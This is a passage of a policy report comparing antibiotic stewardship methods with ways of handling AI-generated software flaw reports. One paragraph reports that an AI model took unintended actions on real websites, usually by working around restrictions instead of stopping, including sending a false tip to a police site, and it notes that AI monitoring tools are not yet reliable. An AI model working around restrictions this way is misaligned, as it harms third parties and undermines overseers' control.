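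Some programmes give doctors an interactive dashboard of their own prescribing figures. *Effectiveness of interactive dashboards to optimize prescribing in general practice*, a review, found a significant effect in 7 of 14 studies, but in only 3 of the 8 on antibiotics. All three also included education. In a trial at six Ontario clinics, some received a package of education, decision aids and feedback, and the others served as controls. *A pragmatic randomized trial of a primary care antimicrobial stewardship intervention* reports 22% lower odds of a prescription in the clinics that received the package, but does not show which part was responsible.

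Crayton, Richardson and colleagues (2020), in *Interventions to improve appropriate antibiotic prescribing in long-term care facilities*, tried to identify which components of 19 care-home programmes worked. For each component, they divided the number of successful programmes that used it by the number of unsuccessful ones. Feedback on behaviour scored highest, at 8, with eight successful programmes and one unsuccessful. However, they counted a programme as at least partly successful if any one outcome improved significantly, and 15 of the 19 qualified. At that rate, about seven of the nine programmes with feedback would have succeeded even if feedback had made no difference.

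### Written reasons and comparison with peers

Most doctors who prescribe antibiotics for a cold probably know that the guidelines advise against it. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the protocol for a trial by Meeker and colleagues, argued that teaching them the guidelines again might therefore do little, and that appealing to social motives might do more. The trial, published in JAMA in 2016, randomly assigned 47 practices with 248 clinicians in Boston and Los Angeles to one or more of three interventions or to none. It lasted 18 months and covered illnesses that antibiotics do not help, such as colds, bronchitis and flu.

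- Suggested alternatives: the electronic health record offered treatments other than antibiotics.
- Accountable justification: the record asked the clinician to type a reason for the prescription, which colleagues could read in the patient's notes. If the clinician typed nothing, the notes would say "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Cancelling the order removed the request. *How effective are social norms interventions* describes these details from the version in an earlier pilot.
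- Peer comparison: a monthly email told clinicians how many of their antibiotic prescriptions were inappropriate, and how that compared with the clinicians who had the lowest rates.

MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* reports that inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in the justification group, from 19.9% to 3.7% in the peer comparison group, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control group. The falls in the first two groups were about seven and five percentage points larger than in the control group, so more than half of each would probably have happened without the intervention. All the clinicians had received education about the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching, and prescribing was already declining. Suggesting alternatives did not work significantly better than no intervention.

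*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell and colleagues, 2016) reports a pilot in which the prescribing rate fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but the researchers could not link that fall to any of the three interventions. Without a control group, the fall could easily have been mistaken for an effect of the interventions.

Meeker's group followed the practices for a year after the interventions stopped. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports the rates.

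| Group | Inappropriate prescribing when the interventions ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The justification group lost about four-fifths of its lead over the control group, and the peer comparison group lost about two-fifths. Only peer comparison was still significantly better than no intervention. Some practices had more than one intervention, so the researchers adjusted for this overlap before testing the differences. They suggested that clinicians quickly noticed when the request for a reason disappeared from the screen, whereas the peer comparison emails may have made careful prescribing part of clinicians' self-image.

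The effects of feedback did not last as well elsewhere. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* followed 29 practices through an educational session and a period of peer comparison. Prescribing fell from 35.2% of visits to 23.0%, then rose to 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped, reversing about half the reduction.

A single letter can slightly reduce prescribing on a national scale. In a trial published in the Lancet in 2016, Hallsworth and colleagues randomised 1,581 of the English general practices that prescribed the most antibiotics in their areas. Doctors in half of these practices received a letter from the Chief Medical Officer saying that their practice prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of practices in its area. Over the next six months, those practices prescribed 3.3% fewer antibiotics than the others, or about 73,000 fewer prescriptions.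 The effect per doctor was small, but posting letters costs very little. The letters also addressed all antibiotic prescribing, much of which is appropriate, while Meeker's trial counted only prescriptions that the guidelines advise against.

### Prompts that show a patient's risk

Hospital doctors often choose a broad-spectrum drug for pneumonia because they fear a resistant infection, although few patients have one. The INSPIRE trials tested whether showing doctors an estimate of that risk as they ordered the drug would change their choice. Gohil, Septimus and colleagues (2024), in *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, randomised 59 American community hospitals. All had ordinary stewardship, and 29 also had the prompts, along with extra education and feedback reports.

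The software estimated each patient's risk from more than 50 factors, including age, past infections, recent antibiotics and how common resistant bacteria were at that hospital. If a doctor ordered a broad-spectrum drug in the first three days for a patient outside intensive care whose estimated risk was below 10%, a prompt recommended a standard drug. The doctor could switch with one click or override the advice.

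Use of broad-spectrum drugs in those three days fell by 28.4% relative to the other hospitals. *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for UTI* describes a parallel trial in the same hospitals, and *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection* (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, 2025) describes a later one on skin infections.

| Infection | Hospitals | Patients | Relative cut in days of broad-spectrum treatment | Average stay, prompts and ordinary stewardship |
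|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 59 | 96,451 | 28.4% | 7.1 and 6.8 days |
| Urinary tract | 59 | 127,403 | 17.4% | 6.5 and 6.3 days |
| Skin and soft tissue | 92 | 118,562 | 28% | 6.4 and 6.5 days |

None of the differences in length of stay was significant, and patients did not go to intensive care sooner. A fourth trial covered abdominal infections. UCI Health gives a range of 17% to 35% for the effects of all four trials, so the abdominal trial must have had the largest effect. In the pneumonia trial, patients who started on a standard drug switched to a stronger one later in hospitals with prompts than in those without. This could be a sign of delay, but slightly fewer patients in the hospitals with prompts needed to switch.

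In the pneumonia trial, only 12.5% of doctors who saw a prompt changed the order, which came to 591 patients. The larger effect came earlier, when doctors chose the first drug. In hospitals with prompts, 26.1% of patients started on a broad-spectrum drug, compared with 35.5% in the other hospitals. At the 35.5% rate, about 2,150 more patients in the hospitals with prompts would have started on one. By this estimate, roughly four-fifths of the patients spared a broad-spectrum drug never triggered a prompt.

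Doctors may have learned from earlier prompts, or from the education and feedback, that resistant infections were rarer than they feared. The trial cannot separate these explanations. Gohil and colleagues attribute much of the effect to the prompt, because use fell within three months and education usually takes longer to work. They also suggest that having the low risk on record eased doctors' fear of lawsuits.

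A doctor could have avoided the prompt by entering a different diagnosis. To keep this from distorting the results, the researchers selected patients by their diagnosis at discharge, whatever the doctor had entered when ordering the drug. In the pneumonia trial, doctors had entered pneumonia for about 80% of these patients in both groups, so few seem to have avoided the prompt this way.

The INSPIRE trials and those by Meeker and Hallsworth measured prescribing and, in the hospitals, some patient outcomes, but they did not test whether resistance fell. Less prescribing often fails to reduce resistance, as happened in England and Sweden, so these trials are strong evidence that information changes behaviour but no evidence that it makes a drug effective again.

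### What the methods need, and what AI has

In all the successful trials, a named person made each decision, there was a standard of good use, such as a guideline, and the organisers could compare one prescriber or hospital with others like it. Except in the trials of letters and emails, the advice also arrived as the person was choosing.

A monthly email about accuracy would do little to change how people report software flaws if they didn't read it or could simply open a new account. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source agent that lets almost anyone search projects for flaws and submit reports automatically. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that many senders can no longer answer maintainers' questions about what they found. He estimated that a popular project used to get two or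 three reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once.

Some projects already have a standard. PHP, for example, has a written policy on what counts as a vulnerability. A platform such as GitHub could compare senders, because it hosts reports for many projects and could count how many of each sender's reports maintainers confirm. Advice at the moment of choice is the easiest part to add, since an AI tool or a submission form can display it automatically.

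Colonoscopy has all four. The hospital knows which doctor performed each examination, the share of patients in whom a doctor finds an adenoma is an accepted measure, and each doctor can be compared with colleagues. If the aim is to preserve unaided skill, a monthly report could show each doctor's detection rate on days without the software, and the booking system could suggest such a day to doctors who haven't had one recently. Hospitals could try this without waiting for the AI companies.

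### Checking findings before maintainers see them

In November 2026, GitHub and its owner Microsoft reported on a pilot that relieved volunteers of checking AI findings. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how the pilot turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects.

商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the steps. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each remaining flaw was real and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. They spent about two days on each project. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in a release.

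One maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick said that reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, 2,000 raw findings would have taken maintainers at least 1,000 hours, while the 99 reports took at most 99. The researchers spent two days checking findings on each of six projects, or 12 days in total. That is about an hour per report sent if one researcher did the work for each project, or nearly seven hours if all seven worked full time.

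Maintainers fixed 56% of the pilot's reports, while 12% of Anthropic's reports had a known patch in the same month. The comparison is biased in the pilot's favour because all six projects came from a list that GitHub already funds, their maintainers had a proposed fix, and Anthropic's count misses some patches. The pilot also had no control group, so we don't know how many flaws the same maintainers would have fixed from ordinary reports. So far, only the 14 released fixes protect users.

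The pilot is closer to a pharmacist's review than to a prompt. Microsoft found the flaws, so it could decide to check them before reporting them, and it bore the cost of checking. The pilot did not change the behaviour of outsiders who send unchecked reports to the same six projects.

An industry clearinghouse might reach more of them. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) describes Athena, a group of about two dozen companies led by Chainguard. Athena plans to remove duplicate reports and send the rest to maintainers in batches. By June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects. Because a clearinghouse holds many unpatched flaws, a mistake there could expose more software than a leak from one project. Chainguard published PHP's October fix a few hours too early.

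### Monitoring by AI companies, and outside auditors

AI companies can see what people ask of the models they host, but they mostly check for dangerous requests. A user who sends volunteer maintainers 200 careless reports of software flaws has probably broken no rule, and the company does not learn how many reports they rejected.

Companies also audit their own models. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that in one case a Claude model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. The police complained that it had taken two months to detect and report this.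 In Toronto, by contrast, the stewardship team reviewed new prescriptions every weekday morning, early enough to change the treatment.

Faster detection depends on better monitors. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

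On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. Audit and feedback depends on comparing practice with a standard, but the auditors may start work before the standards are settled. The companies can easily fix this by using January to prepare.

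The companies choose and pay the auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. The public can judge the results only if the auditors publish them, and a company can compare itself with its peers only if all six auditors measure the same things. The commitments are also voluntary. Hallsworth's letters had no legal force either, but they carried the authority of the Chief Medical Officer and used prescribing figures that the health service already collected for every practice.

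Even good audits of this kind would not replace a stewardship team, because they would examine how a company controls its models, while most of the pressure on maintainers' time comes from how customers use those models.

### A version for flaw reports

Private flaw reports are the most practical place to try all three methods, because many of them pass through one form. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers, explains that for most projects on GitHub the process starts with a private report to whoever administers the code. It also counts 88,601 published vulnerabilities by 29 October 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. A sender would go through the form as follows:

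1. Check before submission. The form looks for duplicates and runs the sender's test case on an isolated copy of the program. It then shows the result with an estimate, for example that maintainers had confirmed 5% of similar reports. One click saves the report as a draft until the sender can reproduce the flaw.
2. Justification. A sender who overrides the advice has to explain how an attacker could reach the flaw. If the box is blank, the report tells the maintainers that the sender gave no explanation.
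3. Peer comparison. Each month an email tells senders what share of their reports maintainers confirmed, next to the share for the most accurate tenth of senders.

The justification field needs the most adaptation. A doctor writes a reason under their own name, in notes that colleagues read, but a language model can fill in a text box in seconds. The field should therefore require something a computer can test, such as a short program that triggers the flaw.

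Peer comparison would suit frequent senders better than occasional ones. If maintainers confirm half of a sender's reports in the long run, chance will typically move the confirmed share by 22 percentage points in a month with five reports, but by less than four points in a month with 200. The platform could also publish a comparison of scanning tools, since each tool accounts for many reports and its maker has a reputation to protect.

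A strict check could also suppress true warnings. PHP's developers suspected a serious flaw in 2024 but could not turn it into an attack for two years. An outsider with the same suspicion would have failed the check's first step. Senders must therefore be able to override the advice, as doctors could in INSPIRE. Maintainers should be able to see the sender's reason, because a well-explained suspicion may deserve more attention than a reproducible but harmless crash.

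### A trial to test it

The trial should randomise projects, as INSPIRE randomised hospitals. Researchers would pair projects with similar numbers of reports and maintainers, give the new form to one project in each pair, and compare the six months before the change with the year after it. The main outcome would be the time from a true report to a released patch. This time is part of the safety margin, so the trial could measure what the form is meant to protect, which the antibiotic trials did not do.

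A trial would need roughly 190 projects to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 28% cut in false reports, which would match the size of INSPIRE's effect. This assumes that, with no new form, about two-thirds of projects would end the year with between 0.45 and 2.2 times as many false reports as they started with. The GitHub pilot had six projects, but Athena already works with 500.

An effect of that size might not stop the queue from growing. The project described earlier handles five reports a week and receives eight, half of them false. In Meeker's trial, written justification left inappropriate prescribing about 59% below what the trend in the control group would predict. The same cut would reduce the four false reports to about 1.6, so 5.6 reports would still arrive each week. The wait would pass 90 days after nearly two years instead of 22 weeks. To stop the backlog growing, the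 form would have to remove three-quarters of the false reports, or the maintainers would need more help with the true ones.

To guard against harm, experts should review a random sample of the drafts that senders abandoned and count how many described real and serious flaws. Researchers should also count the reports that senders redirected to projects with the old form. Discouraged senders might move to those projects, much as restricting cephalosporins in Queens raised the use of imipenem. The comparison projects would then get worse, and the new form would look better than it was.

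After a year, half of the projects with the new form would stop sending the monthly comparison but keep the rest. The practices Meeker studied kept part of their improvement for a year after the emails stopped, but they had a stable group of clinicians. Many people who report flaws are newcomers who would never have seen the comparison.

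## Surveillance: measuring use, measuring erosion and acting on both

Antibiotic surveillance relies on routine counts of how many antibiotics people use and how often bacteria survive them. Both counts need a denominator, because a large hospital uses more antibiotics than a small one and a laboratory that tests more samples finds more resistant ones. Raw totals are therefore a poor measure of prescribing or resistance.

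### Units of use and resistance

Countries usually measure antimicrobial use in defined daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants a day. Danish doctors and hospitals used 16.27 in 2024, according to Statens Serum Institut (2025), Denmark's public-health institute. That is equivalent to 1.6% of the population taking a standard adult dose on any given day. A drug shortage can lower the number and look like careful prescribing. The antibiotic metronidazole, for example, was unavailable in Denmark for a long period in 2024.

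Counting daily doses understates drug use in children. A child who takes a third of the adult dose for nine days counts as three daily doses. Hospitals therefore often count days of therapy, adding one for each drug a patient receives each day, whatever the dose. The child's course then counts as nine. Hospitals divide the total by the number of days patients spent on their wards.

A cancer centre will use more antibiotics than a maternity hospital, so to compare them the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention divides a hospital's actual days of therapy by the number it would predict for wards of that kind. A hospital that records 600 days against a prediction of 500 has a ratio of 1.2. A stewardship team can use the ratio to decide where to look, but the extra 100 days may all have been necessary. A ratio of 1.0 doesn't prove that prescribing is good either, because the prediction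 is based on similar hospitals, which may all overprescribe.

Resistance is usually reported as the share of tested samples that survive a drug, so the figure depends on whom doctors test. Suppose that in each of two regions, 100 of 1,000 infected patients carry resistant bacteria. In the first region, doctors test everyone, and the laboratory reports 10% resistance. In the second, doctors order a test only when the first drug fails, which happens to 80 of the 100 resistant patients and 90 of the other 900. The laboratory there finds resistance in 80 of 170 samples and reports 47%.

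### The global system and the 2024 targets

This bias is probably worst in countries with few laboratories, which makes global comparisons difficult. The World Health Organization has run a shared surveillance system, GLASS, since 2015. By 2023, 127 countries had enrolled and 104 sent in data, according to AMR Insights' summary of the latest report, *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025). Coverage remains limited in Africa, the Americas and parts of Asia.

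The report found resistance in about one in three urinary infections, twice the rate for bacterial infections overall. Doctors often treat simple urinary infections without a test, so the samples may overrepresent the difficult ones. Gavi notes that resistance is rising fastest where health systems are weakest. Selective testing can explain part of a gap between countries, but it explains a rise only if testing has become more selective. Crowding, poor sanitation and interrupted treatment are also plausible causes.

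In September 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a political declaration on antimicrobial resistance. Besides the 70% target for Access drugs, countries agreed to aim for a 10% cut by 2030 in deaths associated with bacterial resistance, from a 2019 baseline of 4.95 million. They also set a target for at least 80% of countries to be able to test for resistance in all the bacteria and fungi that GLASS covers. For farming, they committed to a meaningful reduction in antimicrobial use but set no numerical target.

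Published data can't yet show whether the declaration has changed anything. The latest GLASS report stops at 2023, the year before the declaration. For animals, EMA's *New data on antimicrobials sales and use in animals in the EU* reports a small increase in sales across the European Union, Iceland and Norway in 2024, but the declaration was only three months old when that year ended. The testing target looks far off. In 2023, 104 countries sent data, a little over half of the WHO's members, and a country can send data without being able to test for everything on the list.

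### Denmark's Yellow Card

Global surveillance informs governments but does not oblige anyone to act. Denmark attached an obligation to its farm data. Since about 2000, vets, pharmacies and feed mills have sent records of the antibiotics they supply for livestock to a national database, VetStat. *EMA and EFSA Joint Scientific Opinion* (2017), from the European Union's medicines and food safety agencies, lists each record's contents, including the farm, the prescribing vet, the drug and the animals' species and age group. Officials convert the amounts into daily doses per 100 animals a day. A score of 5 means that, very roughly, 5% of a herd's pigs are under treatment on an average day.

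In 2010 the Danish government limited antibiotic use in each age group of pigs to twice the national average. It expected 5% to 10% of herds to exceed the limit, according to the food ministry's written answer to parliament, *Spørgsmål nr. 11 til B 29 om indsats mod antibiotikaresistens* (Ministeriet for Fødevarer, Landbrug og Fiskeri, 2025). Farmers above the limit receive a Yellow Card, an order to get below it within nine months. Those who fail must agree a plan with a second vet, accept quarterly inspections and pay all the costs. Officials can withdraw the card if the records were wrong or an outbreak of disease justified the treatment.

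Lopes Antunes and Jensen (2020), in *Close to a Decade of Decrease in Antimicrobial Usage*, followed more than 4,000 herds until 2017. Among the heaviest users, antimicrobial use fell by about half in herds of young weaned pigs between the second quarter of 2010 and the first quarter of 2011, and by a similar amount in herds being fattened for slaughter. Officials issued no cards until August 2011, but farmers were sent a letter in the summer of 2010 warning them that they were over the limit or close to it.

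Some of that fall may be chance. Lopes Antunes and Jensen grouped herds by their use in 2008 and 2009, and herds with extreme use in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next. Use in the lowest group did rise slightly, as this would predict. But this effect would not lower the national total, which also fell. Estimates of the fall in antimicrobial use in pigs between 2009 and 2011 range from 25% per animal, in the European agencies' opinion, to about 34% overall. The higher figure combines two annual falls that Emdin, Strong and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions to reduce antimicrobial use in livestock*, take from an earlier evaluation. Denmark had no comparison group, but the timing of the letters makes them a likely cause.

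Use then rose slowly from 2012 to 2014, partly because vets had found a way to make their prescriptions count for less. The official daily dose differed between brands of the same drug. If it was 10 milligrams per kilogram for one brand and 20 for another, the same amount of the drug counted half as much when prescribed as the second brand. Lopes Antunes and Jensen report, from unpublished data, that prescriptions shifted towards brands with higher official doses. In 2014 the government gave all versions of a drug the same official dose and lowered the limits, and use fell again. The register also overstated how many pigs some farms kept, which made their use per animal look low.

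The Danish government has lowered its limits on antibiotic use five times since 2010. Since 2016 it has also given more weight to some types of antibiotic, to reduce the use of critically important ones. A member of parliament asked the ministry whether the scheme could be called a success when it had missed its political targets for 15 years. In its reply, *Spørgsmål nr. 12 til B 29 om indsats mod antibiotikaresistens* (2025), the ministry said that antibiotic use in Danish animals had fallen by 31.2% since 2009. It blamed part of a recent rise among piglets on the European Union's 2022 ban on medicinal zinc, which farmers had used against diarrhoea. The government responded with a 20% cut in the limit from the start of 2026, meant to reduce use in pigs by 8% by 2027 (3tres3, *Denmark to significantly lower antibiotic use limit in pigs*, 2025).

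*Antimicrobial reduction measures applied in Danish pig herds* (2017), a questionnaire study, found that farmers had reduced antibiotic use in a variety of ways, both in herds that had used a lot and in herds that had used little. Even so, macrolide use in fattening pigs continued to rise in 2024, and *E. coli* from healthy pigs became somewhat more resistant to macrolides and aminoglycosides, according to DTU National Food Institute's *DANMAP 2024 shows low resistance in Danish chicken meat* (2025). The share of pig samples susceptible to every drug tested fell by eight percentage points.

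Young cattle, by contrast, received more antibiotics, yet the fully susceptible share of their *E. coli* rose by 11 percentage points, which the institute could not explain. Resistance varies too erratically from year to year to guide a particular farmer. The Yellow Card avoids that problem because officials act on antibiotic use, which the farmer controls, and monitor resistance separately.

### Dutch benchmarks and the health of the animals

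The Netherlands set up an independent authority in 2010, jointly with the livestock industries and the vets' association, to monitor antibiotic use on farms. Vets enter their prescriptions in their practice software, which passes them to a central database. The authority calculates how many days a year the animals on each farm receive antibiotics and compares the result with a benchmark for that livestock sector. It also benchmarks the vets, so a vet whose clients are nearly all heavy users stands out.

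Dutch dairy farms cut their antibiotic use by about 70% between 2009 and 2015 without harm to the animals' health or welfare, according to the review *Exploring antibiotic stewardship interventions within a One Health context*. Benchmarking can't explain the whole cut, because the government also banned preventive treatment in 2013. Emdin and colleagues cite two studies of that ban, in which antibiotic treatment of cows at the end of their milking period fell by 38% and 63%. The study with the smaller fall found no damage to udder health.

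The evidence on animal health elsewhere is more mixed. After Europe banned antibiotics as growth promoters, one research group described more illness and death among livestock. Studies in Sweden and Denmark found little or no effect on chickens and fattening pigs, though newly weaned pigs grew more slowly, which cost about one euro per pig in Denmark. The European agencies' joint opinion reported no effect of the Yellow Card on chronic pleuritis, a lung condition, but pigs can suffer from undertreatment in other ways.

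Resistance in *E. coli* from Dutch livestock fell from 2010 to 2018 and then stayed level for most drugs until 2023. *Flattening Patterns of Antimicrobial Resistance Levels in Indicator E.coli in Dutch Livestock* (2025) found only a limited link between antimicrobial use and resistance in the later years, which is expected if resistance puts the remaining strains at little disadvantage when the drugs aren't used.

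Emdin and colleagues reviewed 40 evaluations of government policies. All 14 studies of antibiotic use in animals reported a reduction, but only 14 of the 28 studies of resistance in animals reported a clear reduction. Thirty-seven of the 40 evaluations had no control group, and none came from Africa, South-East Asia or the Eastern Mediterranean. Measuring antibiotic use on farms and acting on the results reduces use fairly reliably, at least in rich countries with good records, but whether resistance also falls depends on the biology.

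### What anyone measures for AI

The best measure of erosion in software is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used. In 2021 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to repair listed flaws by a deadline, usually two weeks for new ones. Together they resemble a Yellow Card, with a count, a trigger and a deadline, but the order does not bind private companies.

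Incident databases are weaker instruments. The AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs with volunteers, collects reports of harm, mostly from the news. If the number of entries doubles, the rate of harm may have doubled, twice as many people may be using AI, or more journalists may be covering it. Nobody divides the number of entries by the amount of AI use. In 2025 California passed a law that requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These reports should include cases that never reach the press, but developers can report only what they notice.

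Government test reports measure what AI models can do. When Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed both of the institute's simulated attacks, the result showed what an attacker with that model might do, but it could not show how much time defenders had left. Similarly, a laboratory that finds a resistance gene in a bacterium still doesn't know how many patients carry the strain.

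The most useful public record of software flaws has meanwhile become less complete. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, where its analysts used to add details such as severity and affected products to every published flaw. NIST (2026) reported on 15 April that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in early 2026 than in early 2025. Its analysts dealt with nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

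NIST now adds details only to priority flaws, and the criteria include being listed in CISA's catalogue (The Hacker News, 2026). It still publishes the rest, marked as lowest priority, and users can request an analysis by email. It has also stopped routinely giving its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one, so the score often comes from the organisation that makes the software.

The earlier figure of 88,601 flaws published by late October implies about 107,000 for all of 2026. If NIST's analysts matched their record annual output, they could cover 39% of them. Setting priorities is sensible, but it makes the database less useful for surveillance because the analysed flaws are now a selected sample, like the patients whose first drug failed. Average severity before April 2026 is therefore not comparable with average severity afterwards.

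NIST's backlog also shows how reclassifying work can distort an indicator. The agency's analysts had been behind since early 2024, and in April it moved every unanalysed flaw published before 1 March into a category called "Not Scheduled". It did so openly, but a chart of scheduled work would have shown the backlog disappearing while those flaws remained unanalysed.

AI use has no common unit. Companies count tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, but tokens from different models aren't equivalent, just as grams of different antibiotics aren't. A gram of one drug may treat a patient for a day and a gram of another for a week, and a strong model can do with a thousand tokens what a weak model could not do with a million. The companies also hold the data and mostly publish what they choose, such as the share of conversations about each kind of work, whereas Denmark requires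 vets and pharmacies to hand over their records. Nobody can count the use of open-weight models, much as health officials can't count antibiotics bought on the black market.

This gap matters less for software repair than it seems. The reports people send take up maintainers' time, and those written with open-weight models arrive in the same place as any others. Counting reports where they arrive measures the load from every model without access to any company's logs.

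### Three indicators with a response attached

Counting reports per fix would raise false alarms. PHP's security team received about eight reports for every flaw it published, but most of the others only needed to be rejected. It is better to treat a report as completed when the project releases a fix or rejects the report with a reason. The queue then grows whenever more reports arrive than are completed. The thresholds below are starting values for a trial.

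| Indicator | Threshold | Response | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports arriving per report completed, over 13 weeks | Above 1.25 | Frequent senders must attach a working test and a proposed fix, or hold the report | GitHub and other code hosts |
| Reports open for more than 60 days | More than the project completes in two weeks | Outside engineers join the triage within a week | Code hosts, with an independent body publishing the results |
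| Share of exposed systems repaired 14 days after a flaw enters CISA's catalogue | Below 90% | National cyber agencies and hosting companies contact the owners and block the attack where they can | CISA, with firms that scan the internet |

Chance alone would rarely trigger the first threshold. A project that receives and completes an average of five reports a week would exceed a ratio of arrivals to completions of 1.25 in about one quarter out of 40. If arrivals really do run at 1.25 times completions, the wait for a new report takes about a year to pass 90 days, which leaves time to act. Anthropic's reports to open-source projects would have exceeded the threshold. It sent 3,491 between May and November, and maintainers released 532 known patches. Even if maintainers had also rejected half of all the reports, the ratio would have been about 1.5.

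The second indicator counts old reports because an average age can mislead. If ten reports have waited 80 days and 30 new ones arrive the next day, the average age falls from 80 days to about 20, although nobody has fixed anything. For the project that receives eight reports a week and handles five, the count crosses the threshold in the 27th week, about eight weeks before the first unread report reaches its 90-day deadline, provided that the maintainers work in order of arrival. Whoever publishes the figure should include reports that a project has relabelled as unscheduled.

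The third indicator measures whether repairs reach users. After the PHP emergency, Cisco's researchers thought roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch, so this indicator would probably have stayed below 90% however fast the developers worked. Scanning firms can see only systems that face the internet, and some of those don't display their version number, so the published share should come with an estimate of how many systems the scan missed.

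None of the three shows how fast attackers are working. The nearest available measure is the time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack. A report with evidence of an attack in progress should go straight to the maintainers regardless of the queue, just as Danish officials make an exception for a farm with a serious outbreak.

Danish experience suggests how people would get round the rules. Senders might spread their reports over several accounts to avoid being labelled frequent senders, and tired maintainers might reject true reports to improve their ratio. Experts could check a random sample of rejections each quarter. The rules would also need a common definition of a report. Otherwise, someone who bundles 20 flaws into one message would count as a light user, like the vets who changed brands.

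Denmark set its first limits so that officials would expect to issue cards to 5% to 10% of herds. The same method would suit software. After a year of measurement, the organisers could set the second threshold to flag only as many projects as the available engineers can help. GitHub already holds the dates for most private reports, but its owner, Microsoft, sells AI coding tools and so has an interest in how the figures look. An industry body such as the Open Source Security Foundation could publish the figures under rules agreed with maintainers, as the Dutch authority does for farms.

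Projects that take reports by email would be missing from the data at first, just as many poor countries are missing from GLASS, and some of these projects may be among the most overloaded. To take part, they would need only a script that counts the messages in a security mailbox and submits three numbers a month: reports received, reports completed and reports older than 60 days.

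## Paying for reserves and for repair

A company that sells an antibiotic earns nothing from courses that doctors decide not to prescribe. Restriction, advice and measurement do not change that, because they act on the prescriber. Some governments have therefore begun to change how they pay the seller. In software, paying people to repair flaws can also strengthen the shared defences directly.

### Why a held-back drug earns too little

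Companies usually recover the cost of a new drug by promoting it widely while they hold the patent. Doctors are supposed to save a new antibiotic for infections that older drugs cannot treat, so it may sell very little in those years.

Suppose a company needs £20 million a year to recover its costs and charges £1,000 a course, but only 2,000 patients a year need the drug, so it earns £2 million. It can try to persuade doctors to prescribe ten times as much, which speeds up resistance, or it can stop developing antibiotics. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* describes an ideal in which companies develop new antibiotics that are held back until patients need them, and accepts that this is commercially unattractive when revenue depends on sales.

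Under delinked payment, the health service might pay £20 million whether doctors use 2,000 courses or 20,000. The company then has no reason to promote the drug there, since each extra course only adds to its manufacturing costs.

### How Britain sets the fee

A drug must first be active against a bacterium on the World Health Organization's priority list, with preference for bacteria the WHO rates critical. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on the value of treatments, then convenes a panel of experts. The panel scores the drug on effectiveness and unmet need, pharmacological benefits, and benefits to the health system. The total, as a share of the maximum, sets the annual fee for England. The last column assumes that the contract runs for the full 15 years allowed.

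| Score | Annual fee | Total over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | £20 million | £300 million |
| 70–79% | £15 million | £225 million |
| 60–69% | £10 million | £150 million |
| 50–59% | £5 million | £75 million |
| Below 50% | No contract | None |

One percentage point can be worth £5 million a year. Contracts last three years at first, and the health service can renew them until the company's exclusive rights expire. The health service can also move a drug to another band or end the contract if the drug becomes less useful.

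In return, the company must guarantee supply and stop linking its sales representatives' pay to antibiotic sales. Any promotion must be informative and educational. An independent assessor must also confirm that the company's factories meet standards meant to limit resistance in the environment. These duties matter because the company still has a motive to sell in countries that don't pay the fee.

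The fee is also meant to pay for benefits that sales don't reflect, such as insurance value, which is the worth of having a drug available in case resistance spreads, even if hardly anyone takes it now. For the pilot, NICE's committee estimated each drug's value to the health service over 20 years. According to *Missing Pieces of the Puzzle to Address Market Failures for Antibiotics*, the committee assigned at least 60% of that value to the first ten years, a typical period of patent protection, so that the company would receive more of the money while it held the patent.

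### What the scheme has bought

So far England has bought access to two drugs. In its first contracts, signed in June 2022, it promised to pay up to £10 million a year each for Pfizer's ceftazidime/avibactam and Shionogi's cefiderocol, according to *Designing eligibility and evaluation criteria for antibacterial pull incentives* (Anderson, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026).

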